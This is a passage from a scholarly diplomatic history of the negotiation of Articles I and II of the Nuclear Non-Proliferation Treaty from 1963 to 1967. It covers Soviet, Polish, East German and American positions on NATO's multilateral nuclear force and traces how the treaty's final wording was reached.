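By the autumn Khrushchev had come close to accepting Rusk's argument for signing early. On 2 October 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Warsaw gave Władysław Gomulka, Poland's communist leader, a confidential memorandum on the talks. The historian Douglas Selvage translated it and Gomulka's marginal notes in *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1963-1965* (2001). In the memorandum, the Soviet government reported that Washington would ban transfers to national control but would not accept a clause against multilateral forces. Moscow was now prepared to drop that clause if the United States promised, in the treaty or in some other form, not to let West Germany get into a position to take charge of nuclear weapons.

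The socialist states would then go on opposing the MLF from a better position, because a treaty would already have restricted West Germany. If the Americans broke the understanding, the Soviet Union could use a withdrawal clause like the one in the partial test ban treaty it had signed that summer. Moscow expected China and probably France to stay out, but thought the treaty worth having anyway.

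Khrushchev offered to leave the MLF out of the treaty and fight it by other means, so Alberque goes a little too far in summarising the memorandum as a decision not to oppose NATO's nuclear sharing. The offer was still a large concession. Nine months earlier the Soviet government had wanted to keep allied soldiers away from the weapons, and now it asked only for a promise about who would be in charge of them. It also did not make the treaty depend on removing the American warheads already in West Germany.

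### Gomulka's answer

Gomulka called his politburo together the same day, and it rejected the plan unanimously. He then telephoned Khrushchev to ask for a Warsaw Pact meeting. Gomulka later recalled that when he mentioned he was writing a letter about Germany and China, Khrushchev snapped at him to send it to the Chinese.

In the letter, dated 8 October, Gomulka demanded that any treaty explicitly forbid multilateral nuclear forces. He argued that signing a treaty without such a ban would give "silent consent" to West German access. The American veto did not reassure him. He had read that West Germany would pay 40 per cent of the cost, as much as the United States, and he expected the money to buy influence over how Washington used its veto. Gromyko later raised much the same concern with Rusk.

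He was scathing about the withdrawal clause. He wrote that governments should not conclude a treaty they could already foresee renouncing, and beside that passage of the memorandum he noted, "Prohibit the creation of multilateral nuclear forces now". He also thought the concession was badly timed. Selvage takes him to mean that Soviet acceptance would weaken the opposition to the MLF inside NATO, which was a sound tactical point.

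The second half of the letter was about China and gave views Gomulka had not put to his politburo. He thought Moscow should refuse a treaty even if the Americans gave up the MLF. The West had three nuclear powers and the socialist camp had one, so a freeze would favour the West. It would also deepen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, which had been getting worse for several years. China was trying to build a bomb and had denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to stop it from doing so. Gomulka wanted Khrushchev to consult Beijing before agreeing to any such treaty. If NATO went ahead with its force, he and his politburo wanted Moscow to consider a joint force with China. An explicit ban on the MLF would therefore have met the Polish politburo's objection but not all of Gomulka's own.

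### Kuznetsov in East Berlin

Khrushchev sent Kuznetsov, now a deputy foreign minister, to Warsaw, where he failed to change Gomulka's mind. On 11 October Kuznetsov met Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, and his politburo. He described tougher terms than those in the memorandum. The Soviet Union would now try to ban transfers into a non-nuclear state's possession as well as its control, and transfers into the control of any military unit or individual soldier in an alliance's combined forces. Kuznetsov said that this would make a NATO nuclear force "more difficult, if not impossible". He would not promise that the Americans would accept these terms, but added that even the existing American proposal was better than no treaty.

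Ulbricht agreed to this approach, but his main worry was how it would look in Germany. Western news agencies were already reporting that Moscow had stopped resisting the MLF, and East Germany might soon seem to be the only country still against it. Adenauer, in his last days as chancellor, could tell voters that his policy had made further progress. When Kuznetsov assured the meeting that Gromyko was taking a clear line with the Americans, Ulbricht replied that the East Germans knew this but the world did not. He also pointed out that no commitment barred the United States from adding to the nuclear weapons it kept in West Germany. His foreign minister, Lothar Bolz, asked how much further Moscow might retreat and doubted that a right to withdraw would help.

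Alberque writes that East Germany echoed the Polish concerns. Selvage distinguishes more sharply between the two governments, and the East German record supports him. Ulbricht wanted a louder campaign against the MLF, but he did not make a ban on it a condition of the treaty. He cared most about winning recognition for his state. That winter, Gomulka proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons in Poland, Czechoslovakia and the two German states, partly to keep MLF ships out of West German ports on the Baltic. Ulbricht pre-empted him with a plan for an agreement between the two Germanies, which West Germany could hardly have signed without recognising East Germany.

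### What Gromyko told Washington

Gromyko saw Kennedy at the White House on 10 October, the day before Kuznetsov's meeting in East Berlin. According to the State Department record, he said the plan for a NATO multilateral force was the obstacle to an agreement. Kennedy repeated the American argument that the force would discourage a German bomb, and said its failure would leave a vacuum. Gromyko said he could not see why, since a general treaty would itself solve the problem if West Germany joined it.

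At the end of the month Moscow sent its allies its own report of the Washington talks. In Selvage's summary, Gromyko had warned of "dire consequences" and then asked whether the Americans could agree that the force would never be created. Selvage infers that Moscow would have signed a treaty without an explicit ban in return for a promise to drop the force later. Gomulka was appalled, and noted on his copy of the report that the Soviet Union had made the proposal despite Polish opposition.

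The memorandum and Gromyko's words conflict less than they seem to. Moscow had told Warsaw that it would keep opposing the MLF whether or not the treaty forbade it, so Gromyko could attack the plan in Washington without departing from that line. But he asked for more than the memorandum's minimum, which was a promise about West Germany alone. He may have started with a demand he was prepared to reduce. Gomulka's protest may also have hardened Gromyko's position, though the timing makes this uncertain. Gomulka had telephoned on 2 October, but his letter reached Khrushchev only in the second week of the month, perhaps after Gromyko had spoken to Kennedy.

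Some Americans did notice the softer position. Selvage cites a memoir by Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1965. Seaborg recalled Bundy suggesting that year that Moscow might return to its apparent 1963 stance, which was to sign a non-proliferation treaty more or less on American terms and withdraw if the MLF came into existence.

According to a cable the Australian embassy sent to the Department of External Affairs (1963) on 18 October, Rusk told the French foreign minister that the Russians were definitely interested, but that the United States would not sign unless communist China did too. This American condition made a quick agreement unlikely, since Moscow had already told Poland that China would probably refuse. The talks could have failed on this point even if Gromyko had offered the memorandum's terms in full.

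### China, Bonn and Khrushchev's fall

Khrushchev met Gomulka secretly in eastern Poland in January 1964, and they quarrelled. Gomulka described their differences to his central committee that November, in a speech reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*. He said Khrushchev "truly believed" that the MLF would not alter the military balance and might help to keep West Germany from getting a national bomb. Khrushchev thought, by this account, that the MLF would tie West Germany to the United States, which would restrain it, whereas a West Germany allied with France might eventually get atomic weapons from the French. Kennedy had made nearly the same argument to Gromyko. Gomulka was not a neutral witness, because he was explaining why Khrushchev had deserved to fall, but he also told the committee that the Soviet Union had never officially stopped opposing the MLF.

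China gave Khrushchev a reason to compromise. A treaty would not have bound China unless it signed, but Gromyko told Kennedy that staying out would make China's political position "more difficult and delicate". Khrushchev also wanted calm in Europe in case the dispute with China turned into a war. At the January meeting he told Gomulka that he would order a nuclear strike if Chinese troops crossed the border.

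Khrushchev therefore also sought an understanding with Bonn. Polish and East German leaders feared a repeat of the 1922 Treaty of Rapallo, in which Germany and Soviet Russia came to terms. In July 1964 Khrushchev sent his son-in-law, the newspaper editor Alexei Adzhubei, to West Germany. Over beer with Strauss, Adzhubei reportedly said that Moscow would "just as soon give you Germans a hundred hydrogen bombs" and let them deal with the Chinese. Adzhubei was a notorious talker, so this is poor evidence of Soviet policy, but it still did damage. Polish intelligence obtained recordings of some of his conversations. Selvage's *Poland and the Sino-Soviet Rift, 1963-1965* recounts that a senior Soviet official, Yuri Andropov, listened to the tape in Warsaw and took a transcript back to Moscow.

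Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964. Mikhail Suslov, who led the attack, told the Soviet central committee that Adzhubei had made "unacceptable judgments" about policy towards both German states and had harmed relations with Poland and East Germany. Selvage thinks the visit contributed more to Khrushchev's fall than historians had supposed. Khrushchev faced many other charges, including erratic behaviour and the break with China, and it is hard to say how much this one mattered.

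China tested its first bomb two days later. No treaty could now stop China from becoming a nuclear power, so the Soviets had one less reason to make concessions on the MLF in exchange for a treaty. The test also made moot Gomulka's objection that a treaty would be aimed at Beijing.

The new leaders, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, did not change course at once. In late October Gomulka was still complaining to the Hungarian leader, János Kádár, that the Soviets in general underestimated the MLF, which suggests that Khrushchev had not been alone in his view. By December the Soviet position had clearly changed. Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, told East German officials who were drafting a treaty to stress the "inseparable link" between the MLF and the spread of nuclear weapons. By then the MLF was failing inside NATO, so Moscow risked less by insisting on a ban.

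The Warsaw Pact met in January 1965 to approve the East German draft, but Romania blocked it. Romania's leaders wanted to consult China first. Gomulka had wanted the same in 1963, but this time he argued against them. Brezhnev said that the Soviet Union would submit its own draft to the United Nations.

### Reading Soviet motives

Most of the evidence for the offer comes from Polish and East German party archives. It shows what Moscow told its allies and how they responded, but not what Soviet leaders said to one another before the memorandum went out. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat, notes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that many of the documents were still secret. The archives are still good evidence that the offer was serious, because Moscow had little reason to invent a concession that was bound to upset its allies.

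Fear of West Germany best explains the memorandum, because Moscow would not give up a bar on West German control but would give up the rest. Brezhnev took the same position in March 1967, when he told Romanian leaders that the treaty was "mainly directed against" West Germany and would be unthinkable without its signature. The Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit* describes the record of that meeting. Brezhnev was trying to win over a reluctant ally, but he had no obvious need to exaggerate this point to the Romanians, who were improving their own relations with Bonn. Fear alone does not explain why Moscow was willing to forgo a ban on the MLF in 1963 but insisted on one a year later.

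Pressure from allies explains part of the change, but the Wilson Center account overstates its effect in concluding that Polish and East German objections "ultimately scuttled the agreement". Ulbricht had accepted the Soviet approach, the Americans had turned down Gromyko's proposal and wanted China's signature, and Khrushchev was still defending his view of the MLF three months after Gomulka's letter. Polish resistance probably mattered more once Khrushchev's rivals could use it against him and the Chinese test had weakened the case for compromise.

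Soviet leaders also hoped to divide NATO. At the 1967 meeting, Brezhnev spoke of the treaty helping to shatter the alliance, and Gromyko dwelt on the quarrels it was already causing within NATO. In 1963, however, it was Gomulka who argued for dividing NATO, and he did so to oppose the Soviet plan. He wrote to Khrushchev that "everything that contributes to the weakening and decay of NATO" served the socialist states, and complained that they were doing too little to set France against the United States. He would hardly have needed to say this if Moscow had already been using the treaty talks mainly to split the alliance.

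## Drafting Articles I and II, 1965–1966

Brezhnev had promised a Soviet draft of the treaty, but the United States tabled one first. It gave its draft to the ENDC on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union brought a rival text to the United Nations on 24 September. The Americans amended theirs in March 1966, and by December the two sides had agreed on the wording that became Articles I and II. Read literally, the four texts would have allowed or forbidden the following:

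| Text | Key words on transfer | MLF with a US veto | MLF without a US veto | Two-key weapons | Allied consultation and training | US weapons on allied soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, August 1965 | "into the national control of any non-nuclear State" | Allowed | Allowed only if an existing nuclear power gave up its own force | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Doubtful |
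| US amendments, March 1966 | National control still the test, with a wider ban on acts through an alliance | Allowed | Allowed only if another nuclear power held a veto | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Final articles, December 1966 | "to any recipient whatsoever" | Forbidden if the force owned the warheads | Forbidden | Allowed in peacetime | Allowed | Allowed |

### Two drafts and a possible trade

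The American draft relied on the phrase "national control", as the 1962 declaration had. Selezneva quotes its main promise, that nuclear states would not transfer weapons into the national control of a non-nuclear state, even "indirectly, through a military alliance". They would also do nothing else to increase the number of states and other organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". A jointly owned fleet would have complied with both promises as long as the United States kept its veto, because no member would have had national control of the fleet and it could not have fired independently.

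The rule about numbers could even have allowed a force without an American veto, if Britain or France had merged its own weapons into it. The force would have been a new organisation with independent power, but the total would have stayed the same. Soviet delegates concentrated on the simpler case of a force with an American veto, and complained that the rule would allow "a whole multilateral fleet" with hundreds of missiles.

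The Soviet draft closed that gap with much broader language. It barred nuclear states from transferring weapons "in any form" to the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of them, and from giving them a right to "participate in" the weapons' ownership, control or use. It also barred giving military units from non-nuclear states nuclear weapons, or control over their "emplacement and use", even if those units were under an alliance's command. Kuznetsov had described nearly the same terms in East Berlin two years earlier.

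Thomas Hughes, Hilsman's successor as head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, analyzed the draft within five days. In *Soviet Conditions about Western Nuclear Arrangements for a Nondissemination Treaty*, Hughes (1965) explained the three Russian nouns in the key phrase by comparing a weapon to a car. Ownership was like having one's name on the registration. He translated the second noun as "disposition", though the published English text gives it as "control", and compared it to holding the keys, as a garage attendant does to move the car. Use was like driving it. An ally that helped store an American bomb, or flew an aircraft carrying one, could fall under such terms without owning the bomb.

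Hughes thought that the ban on passing information about the "application" of nuclear weapons might be the broadest. It seemed to cover joint planning and the training of allied pilots. It could even cover teaching troops without nuclear weapons how to operate on a nuclear battlefield, since that involves knowing what the weapons do. He noted that the draft, taken literally, would also have stopped some Warsaw Pact activities. He doubted that studying the wording closely could settle what Moscow would accept, because he believed Soviet diplomats were deliberately keeping it vague.

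Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on arms control for the National Security Council, was more hopeful. In a memorandum to Bundy on 4 October, which Alberque quotes, Keeny wrote that the Soviet language would prohibit NATO's existing arrangements unless there was a clear understanding to the contrary, a problem that had always worried him about the quarrel over the MLF. But such a broad demand also gave Moscow something to concede, and Keeny wrote that the Soviets "might eventually propose to give up the language outlawing our NATO arrangements" if Washington gave up the MLF.

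The United States would have given up little in the trade. Johnson had stopped pressing the allies for the fleet ten months earlier, while the existing arrangements covered thousands of warheads and the war plans built around them. The Soviet Union would have dropped a clause that no American president was likely to sign, in return for what Gromyko had asked of Rusk in December 1964.

There were already signs that Moscow might be interested. Hughes reports that on 1 September a Polish official named Skowronski suggested much the same bargain to an American, in which the West would drop the MLF and the Soviets would not object to McNamara's committee. In late October Rusk asked Dobrynin directly whether the Soviet draft was aimed at NATO's existing arrangements. According to Alberque, Dobrynin replied that it was aimed only at stopping proliferation.

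That June, however, the chief Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, had put McNamara's committee in the same class as the MLF. Hughes believed that for the moment Moscow cared more about exploiting NATO's divisions than about getting a treaty. He expected it to "accept what it cannot change" once the allies had settled their argument, as it seemed to have done with the two-key weapons in West Germany. He and Keeny differed mainly over what Washington should do in the meantime. If Hughes was right, a treaty had to wait until NATO settled its argument, whereas Keeny saw that the United States could offer to end the argument and ask for something in return.

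### Loop-holes and a definition

Both governments brought rival resolutions to the General Assembly that autumn. The Assembly instead adopted a text from the eight ENDC members that belonged to neither alliance. Resolution 2028, reprinted in NATO's collection of documents on the talks, passed on 19 November 1965 by 93 votes to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining. It laid down five principles for the treaty. Both sides went on quoting one of them, that the treaty should be "void of any loop-holes" through which nuclear or non-nuclear powers might spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, in any form. The other four were a fair balance of obligations, progress towards disarmament, workable provisions to make the treaty effective, and respect for regional zones without nuclear weapons.

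The word "loop-holes" was close to what Soviet delegates had been saying about the American draft. But the resolution did not define proliferation, so the United States could vote for it and still maintain that NATO's arrangements were not a loophole. Three days later the White House said publicly that it had made warheads available to allies, that custody "remains with the United States", and that nobody could use them without the president's specific authorisation. On 8 December Rusk quoted the clause to Dobrynin as a reason to finish the treaty quickly.

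Premier Kosygin quoted it back to Johnson a month later, in a letter that Dobrynin delivered on 11 January 1966. He asked Johnson to explain what NATO was planning, said that West Germany's ultimate aim was plainly "the possession of nuclear weapons", and warned of Soviet countermeasures if it got access to them through a multilateral force, an Atlantic force or "some 'atomic committee'". The New York Times had published a mock obituary of the MLF less than three weeks before, but Kosygin either was not convinced that the MLF was dead or did not want to give up a useful complaint.

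In his reply, probably of 23 January, Johnson defined proliferation as a country without nuclear weapons getting a nuclear force of its own, or gaining the power to fire such weapons without an established nuclear state explicitly agreeing at the time. Alberque rightly presents this as a reassurance about West Germany, but it also committed the United States to the view that owning part of a fleet, serving on its ships and carrying an American bomb on a German aircraft were not proliferation, since none of them gave a country the power to fire without such agreement. Because the consent of any "existing nuclear nation" would do, an allied force subject only to a British or French veto would not have counted as proliferation either.

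When the ENDC reconvened in Geneva, Johnson sent it a message that moved partway towards the Soviet position. He was willing to agree that the treaty's prohibitions should also cover acts carried out through third countries, groups of countries or military units under an alliance's command. In March 1966 the Americans amended their draft accordingly. Alberque summarises the change as a wider ban on manufacturing, testing or acquiring nuclear weapons, even as part of a military alliance. The amended draft still did not prohibit an alliance from owning nuclear weapons itself, as long as a nuclear power kept its veto. The Soviets replied that the treaty must also forbid transfers "into the control of any group of states".

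In a statement in Geneva during the same months, though, the Soviet Union called the MLF the "principal obstacle" and said it could sign if the treaty banned transfers to a multilateral group within an alliance. It set no such condition on the weapons already in Europe. Selezneva writes that George Bunn, the chief lawyer of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled that Washington took this as a hint of the bargain Keeny had expected.

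### Soundings in the summer of 1966

In June Rusk asked officials for a simpler version of the main articles that took account of Soviet worries about "physical access" to the weapons. Timerbaev, a Soviet participant in the talks, attributes much of what followed to Rusk's change of mind. Also in June, Dobrynin told Foster that Moscow was not concerned about NATO's existing arrangements or about fuller consultation. Soviet questions about the American draft now focused on whether an ally could take possession of an American weapon and decide to use it over American objections.

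Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, then tried out a short text on Alexei Roshchin, who had just replaced Tsarapkin. It banned transfers to any non-nuclear government but did not mention groups of governments. If Roshchin asked about the omission, Fisher's instructions were to say only that he wanted to see whether simple wording could avoid some of the old difficulties. In conversations on 28 July and 8 August, Roshchin called the text a step in the right direction but said it could not be a basis for negotiation without a ban on transfers to groups.

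Foster accepted this. In his 30 August memorandum advising Rusk to end the hardware solution, he also wrote that no treaty was possible unless it dealt with groups of states. He thought that such a treaty could still allow consultation and the two-key agreements. On 9 September Bunn told the Soviet embassy more plainly that the United States would not sign anything that changed NATO's nuclear agreements or prohibited consultation. He said it understood the fear that McNamara's committee might one day decide by vote to use American weapons, and had no intention of allowing this. Dobrynin had raised the same danger with Rusk in 1963.

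According to Timerbaev, Gromyko's instructions for New York required the treaty to close every loophole and spell out what it prohibited. But the Foreign Ministry had already concluded that consultation in McNamara's committee need not prevent an agreement, since the proposed treaty did not refer to it. Alberque treats Gromyko's willingness to list only prohibitions as an important concession made on 24 September. Timerbaev's account indicates that this concession was already in Gromyko's instructions when he arrived.

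### Rusk and Gromyko in New York

Rusk and Gromyko met at the Waldorf Towers on 22 September. Johnson's advisers had wanted to ask whether Moscow would sign if the United States guaranteed that it would never surrender its veto over firing nuclear weapons. Rusk promised that only the president could order the use of American nuclear weapons, inside an alliance or out of it. According to the State Department record, Gromyko said that "this was not the question here". He wanted to know whether the plans for an MLF or an ANF still existed, because the Soviet Union regarded any such force as a form of access to nuclear weapons. He said Moscow would be "fully satisfied" if there were no such plans and Washington accepted a ban on both direct and indirect transfer.

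The Soviet account of the meeting, in *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), has some details that the American one lacks. Gromyko said that it made no real difference if the West Germans on a nuclear-armed ship were serving alongside Americans and Britons. When he remarked that Rusk must know better than he did whether the plans were still alive, Rusk interjected that he did not know. Rusk later said that the United States had its own reasons, apart from Soviet wishes, for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. He asked the Soviet side to leave this comment out of its record, but the note-taker included it. The remark is believable because, according to the American record, Rusk attributed the policy two days later to "quite harsh and selfish" national interest.

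On 23 September the Soviet delegation sent the General Assembly a declaration accusing the West of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Alberque writes that the Americans felt betrayed and that Rusk reacted sharply the following evening. The State Department record of that evening's talk on the treaty does not mention the declaration, and its tone is friendly. Rusk urged Gromyko not to worry about "the ghosts of the future" and estimated that they already agreed on 99 per cent of the problem. Neither country would transfer nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear state, help one to build them, or delegate the right to fire its own.

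American and Soviet experts had spent the afternoon on three versions of Article I. Foster explained that the negotiators had already deleted "right to fire" and "access". The Americans could not accept a ban on transferring the "right to fire" unless it made an exception for orders from the president, and "access" had also caused problems. The Soviet side had proposed adding "control over" the weapons, and the Americans had agreed.

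The drafters still had to decide how to describe the forbidden recipients. One version named military alliances and groups of states. Foster said this was entirely consistent with American law but "politically unwise" at that moment. Erhard was due in Washington two days later, when he would give up on the hardware solution, and a treaty that singled out alliances would have looked like a public rebuff. Another version avoided the problem by banning transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". Timerbaev reports that Bunn credited the phrase to Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser.

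Foster thought that these words answered all the Soviet objections, but Gromyko disagreed. He complained that the American drafts treated alliances as "mere transmitters" of weapons, whereas he wanted to stop non-nuclear states from owning or controlling the weapons as members of an alliance. He once used three teacups to illustrate the difference. He also objected that "any recipient whatsoever" seemed to prohibit a state from transferring weapons to itself.

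In their conversation, Rusk and Gromyko settled more by leaving issues out than by agreeing on them. When Rusk raised consultation, Gromyko said he was not bringing it up in connection with the treaty, which should state what was prohibited rather than what was allowed. This suited both governments because Washington could tell its allies that whatever the treaty did not forbid remained lawful, and Moscow did not have to endorse NATO's nuclear planning. Gromyko reserved the right to return to consultation separately. When Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines already assigned to NATO would violate the treaty, Gromyko said he did not know and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements.

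Rusk also said that they were discussing only peacetime. If war came, he said, "all bets were off", and all the allies would decide whether to go to war. The United States needed this understanding because, under the two-key arrangement, an American would hand a warhead to an allied crew in wartime, which a treaty against transferring nuclear weapons would on its face forbid. Alberque writes that both sides agreed on the point. In the American record, Gromyko set it aside as a political matter and did not accept it, although by mid-October Rusk was telling American officials that Gromyko had agreed. The treaty contains no exception for war.

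### The working group

The two ministers left the drafting to a small group. Foster, Bunn and Samuel De Palma represented the United States. Alberque and Selezneva name Roshchin, Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov on the Soviet side. Timerbaev lists Lev Mendelevich instead of Shustov, and the American records confirm that Mendelevich attended the ministers' talks. The group usually met in Foster's hotel room and worked in English to save time. Its agreements were ad referendum, meaning neither government was bound until it approved them.

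By 30 September the two sides had a text that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to a non-nuclear state, directly or indirectly, either individually or "collectively with other members of a military alliance". The Soviet negotiators had dropped their ban on "participation in" nuclear arrangements and the word "access", either of which could have been used against consultation and two-key weapons. They had also dropped the ban on sharing information about the use of nuclear weapons, which threatened training, and the reference to "emplacement", which threatened the bases. The Americans had abandoned the term "national control". Bunn later said that the United States had got rid of language that might embarrass NATO, and the Soviets had won a ban on transfers through a group of states.

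This was nearly the bargain that Keeny had foreseen, but Johnson would not accept the wording. He discussed it with his advisers at Camp David on 1 and 2 October. Fisher and Meeker had written to Rusk to defend the wording, arguing that it did not affect existing agreements with allies and that a treaty limited to national control was unobtainable. Officials who dealt with Germany disliked the explicit mention of alliances, and some still hoped to preserve a multilateral force. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that he agreed with Rusk about the danger of moving too fast without the allies. Eugene Rostow, a State Department official who was present, remembered Johnson going further, ruling out any transfer of nuclear weapons but not wanting to exclude a collective arrangement for ever.

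Gromyko saw Johnson and Rusk in Washington on 10 October and still wanted an explicit ban on transfers to alliances, but he confirmed that the articles should not prohibit consultation. Rusk assured him that West Germany would never be able to fire a nuclear weapon without American consent. Gromyko was "prepared to accept that this is the intention of the United States Government", but he reserved judgement about the intentions of others. Two days later, according to Timerbaev, Gromyko advised Moscow to stop resisting the American formula. He reasoned that a ban on giving nuclear weapons to anyone at all ruled out every kind of transfer, and he noted that the Americans themselves said it covered transfers to a bloc.

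On 15 October Rusk sent Johnson a draft of Article I for approval with five assurances about its effects, which Alberque lists:

- It would not disturb existing arrangements.
- It would not affect NATO's decision to go to war or the creation of a nuclear planning committee.
- The United States could still assign more Polaris submarines or other weapons to NATO.
- A multilateral body with non-nuclear members could still exist, as long as it did not obtain ownership of the warheads.
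- A federated European state could still succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members.

Johnson approved the text but reportedly gave it less than "one chance in a hundred" of Soviet acceptance. His doubt is understandable, since Soviet spokesmen had attacked almost everything on the list within the past eighteen months, and the fourth item came close to describing the MLF. An American minister gave these assurances to an American president, so they are good evidence of how Washington read the draft, but they do not show that Moscow read it the same way.

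On 19 October Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, gave the allies an encouraging account of Gromyko's position. He said that Gromyko had no objection to nuclear planning and consultation, and even that Gromyko regarded nuclear arrangements within an alliance as a matter for the allies themselves. The allies heard this remark only through Rusk and Cleveland, who both wanted to calm them. Cleveland's account did not reassure Bonn, and a week later the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, told the State Department that his government could not consider joining the treaty until NATO had settled its own nuclear question.

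Alberque calls the text of 15 October a joint draft, but the negotiators went on exchanging versions for another seven weeks. Foster offered a ban on transfer to a non-nuclear state "individually" or by virtue of its membership in an alliance. The Soviets turned this down because, without a word like "collectively", it might still let an alliance receive weapons as a body. They proposed to ban transfer to anyone whatsoever and to mention groups of states as well, but the Americans refused. On 10 November the Soviet government accepted Gromyko's advice. A week later its negotiators still submitted another draft that explicitly mentioned collective transfers. They were evidently trying once more for the stronger wording, knowing they could settle for less.

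In the last round the Americans proposed two formulas. They preferred the one that banned giving anyone control over nuclear weapons. The other banned giving anyone either the weapons or control over them. The Soviet negotiators under Roshchin were willing to consider this broader formula, and the final article follows it. Early in December the group recommended agreed texts of both articles to the two governments. Seaborg, of the Atomic Energy Commission, reportedly said that the draft prohibited the multilateral force without poking the Germans in the nose.

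The timing helped, because a new West German coalition had just taken office. Its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told the American ambassador on 8 December that Germany did not want to possess nuclear weapons. Timerbaev writes that NATO's ministers accepted the two articles later that month. Alberque, who worked from the alliance's records, says only that Rusk showed the articles to the British, Canadian, French, West German and Italian foreign ministers. Alberque's account is more likely, since the allies were still questioning the text well into 1967. The wording of the articles did not change again.

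### What the words do

Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance, a jointly owned fleet or a company is a recipient as much as a state is, so the phrase covers the recipients that Moscow wanted listed without mentioning NATO. It also makes no exception for nuclear powers, so the United States may not give finished weapons to Britain either, a consequence that neither government dwelt on in New York. The article's other promise, not to assist or encourage the building or acquisition of nuclear weapons, covers only help to states without them, so American help with British weapon design could continue. The final text therefore met about half of the Soviet complaint of 1963 about exchanges among the Western powers.

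The treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons". The United States had preferred to ban only the transfer of control, which would have let it give allies a share in the warheads as long as it kept its veto. This was the original design of the MLF. Banning the transfer of the weapons themselves made joint ownership unlawful even with an American veto. The ban on transferring control also rules out arrangements in which the warheads stay American but an ally gains the power to fire them. A NATO committee that could order their use by majority vote would break the treaty even if no warhead changed hands.

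The treaty does not define control. In the working group the Americans explained it as the right or ability to use nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power, which was Johnson's definition of January. Timerbaev says that the Soviet side did not oppose this but added that control also included possession and supervision. The difference was partly linguistic. As Hughes had pointed out, the Russian word *kontrol* ordinarily means checking or auditing, although Soviet diplomats had also learned to use it in the American sense. Under the wider meaning, an allied crew that handled an American bomb in peacetime came much closer to having control of it.

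The first American draft also contained the phrase "directly, or indirectly", but there it only prohibited passing a weapon through an alliance into one country's national control. It did not stop the alliance from keeping the weapon, which was the point of Gromyko's teacups. Moscow needed both phrases in the final text, because "any recipient" covers an alliance that keeps a weapon and "indirectly" covers an alliance that passes one on to a member.

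Both articles also apply to "other nuclear explosive devices". The Americans proposed this wording to cover explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation, and the Soviets agreed. Rusk had told Gromyko on 22 September that India wanted to keep the right to carry out such explosions, and that a country able to do so could also make a bomb.

The wording does not quite close one gap, because the articles cover weapons and explosive devices but not ships, aircraft or missiles. Rusk's fourth assurance relied on this. Allies could in theory own a fleet together and help to crew it if the warheads on board remained American property in American custody. Moscow would have called that access, but it had given up that word in the negotiations. Timerbaev explains that the Soviet side felt able to stop insisting on an explicit ban because the talks had made clear that the multilateral force was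 off the agenda. To that extent it was relying on American policy as well as on the text, which Gromyko had refused to do in 1964.

Article II places the matching obligations on non-nuclear members. They undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, or control over them, from "any transferor whatsoever", directly or indirectly, not to make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. These obligations matter most when the supplier has not signed. Khrushchev, for instance, had worried about West Germany getting a bomb from the French. Article I could not bind France unless it joined, but Article II would still prohibit West Germany from accepting the bomb.

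Article I bars nuclear states from helping others build a bomb, but Article II bars non-nuclear states only from accepting such help, not from giving it. Timerbaev attributes the omission to a lack of foresight, since few people in 1966 thought of non-nuclear countries as suppliers, even though Norway had already sold Israel heavy water for its reactor. At the treaty's 1980 review conference, several governments, including the Scandinavians, proposed stating that the duty not to help applied to everyone, but most members preferred not to reopen the text.

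## The 1967 answers to the allies, Soviet silence and Russia's later charge

By December 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed on the wording of Articles I and II but had not written down what it allowed. The United States still had to persuade its allies, above all West Germany, that the treaty would not change NATO's nuclear arrangements. That would be very hard to do if Soviet diplomats were publicly saying the opposite.

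### Twelve questions from Bonn

The West German government wanted to know exactly how the Soviet negotiators had understood the text. On 18 January 1967 Foster answered twelve detailed questions from Ambassador Knappstein and his counsellor, Berndt von Staden. Alberque places the meeting in Bonn, but Washington seems more likely, since Knappstein was the ambassador there. Foster said the Soviet side had agreed that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was permitted. The United States could therefore keep basing and modernising nuclear weapons in Europe, and the allies could keep discussing their use. Allied forces could own, handle and train on the aircraft and missiles, as long as they had no real warheads. Foster repeated that the treaty would not hold in a general war.

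The West Germans said they were satisfied, though Foster had warned them not to expect the Soviets to be "enthusiastic about some of our interpretations".

*Challenges of Policymaking in Responsible Nuclear Weapons Stewardship* (Ford, 2019) reports that Foster also told the Germans that Moscow had stopped arguing that the treaty would make NATO's arrangements unlawful. Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, was replying to Russian accusations. In the same account, Foster said more cautiously that the Soviets "seemed" reconciled to consultation within NATO, and that they had dropped language that would have prohibited training allied troops. But dropping a clause did not necessarily mean that the Soviets had conceded the point. In October 1966, Gromyko had advised Moscow to stop asking for an explicit ban on transfers to alliances because he thought the general ban already covered them.

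### A plan for Soviet silence

In late February 1967 American officials aimed only to "achieve Soviet silence, or non-contradiction" when they explained the treaty in public, especially at the Senate's ratification hearings. Rusk wrote that the two governments could hardly claim to have a treaty while publicly contradicting each other on a crucial point. Open Soviet opposition would also give critics in West Germany and Italy a pretext for rejecting the treaty. He thought Washington would be in a strong position if Moscow did not challenge the American statements.

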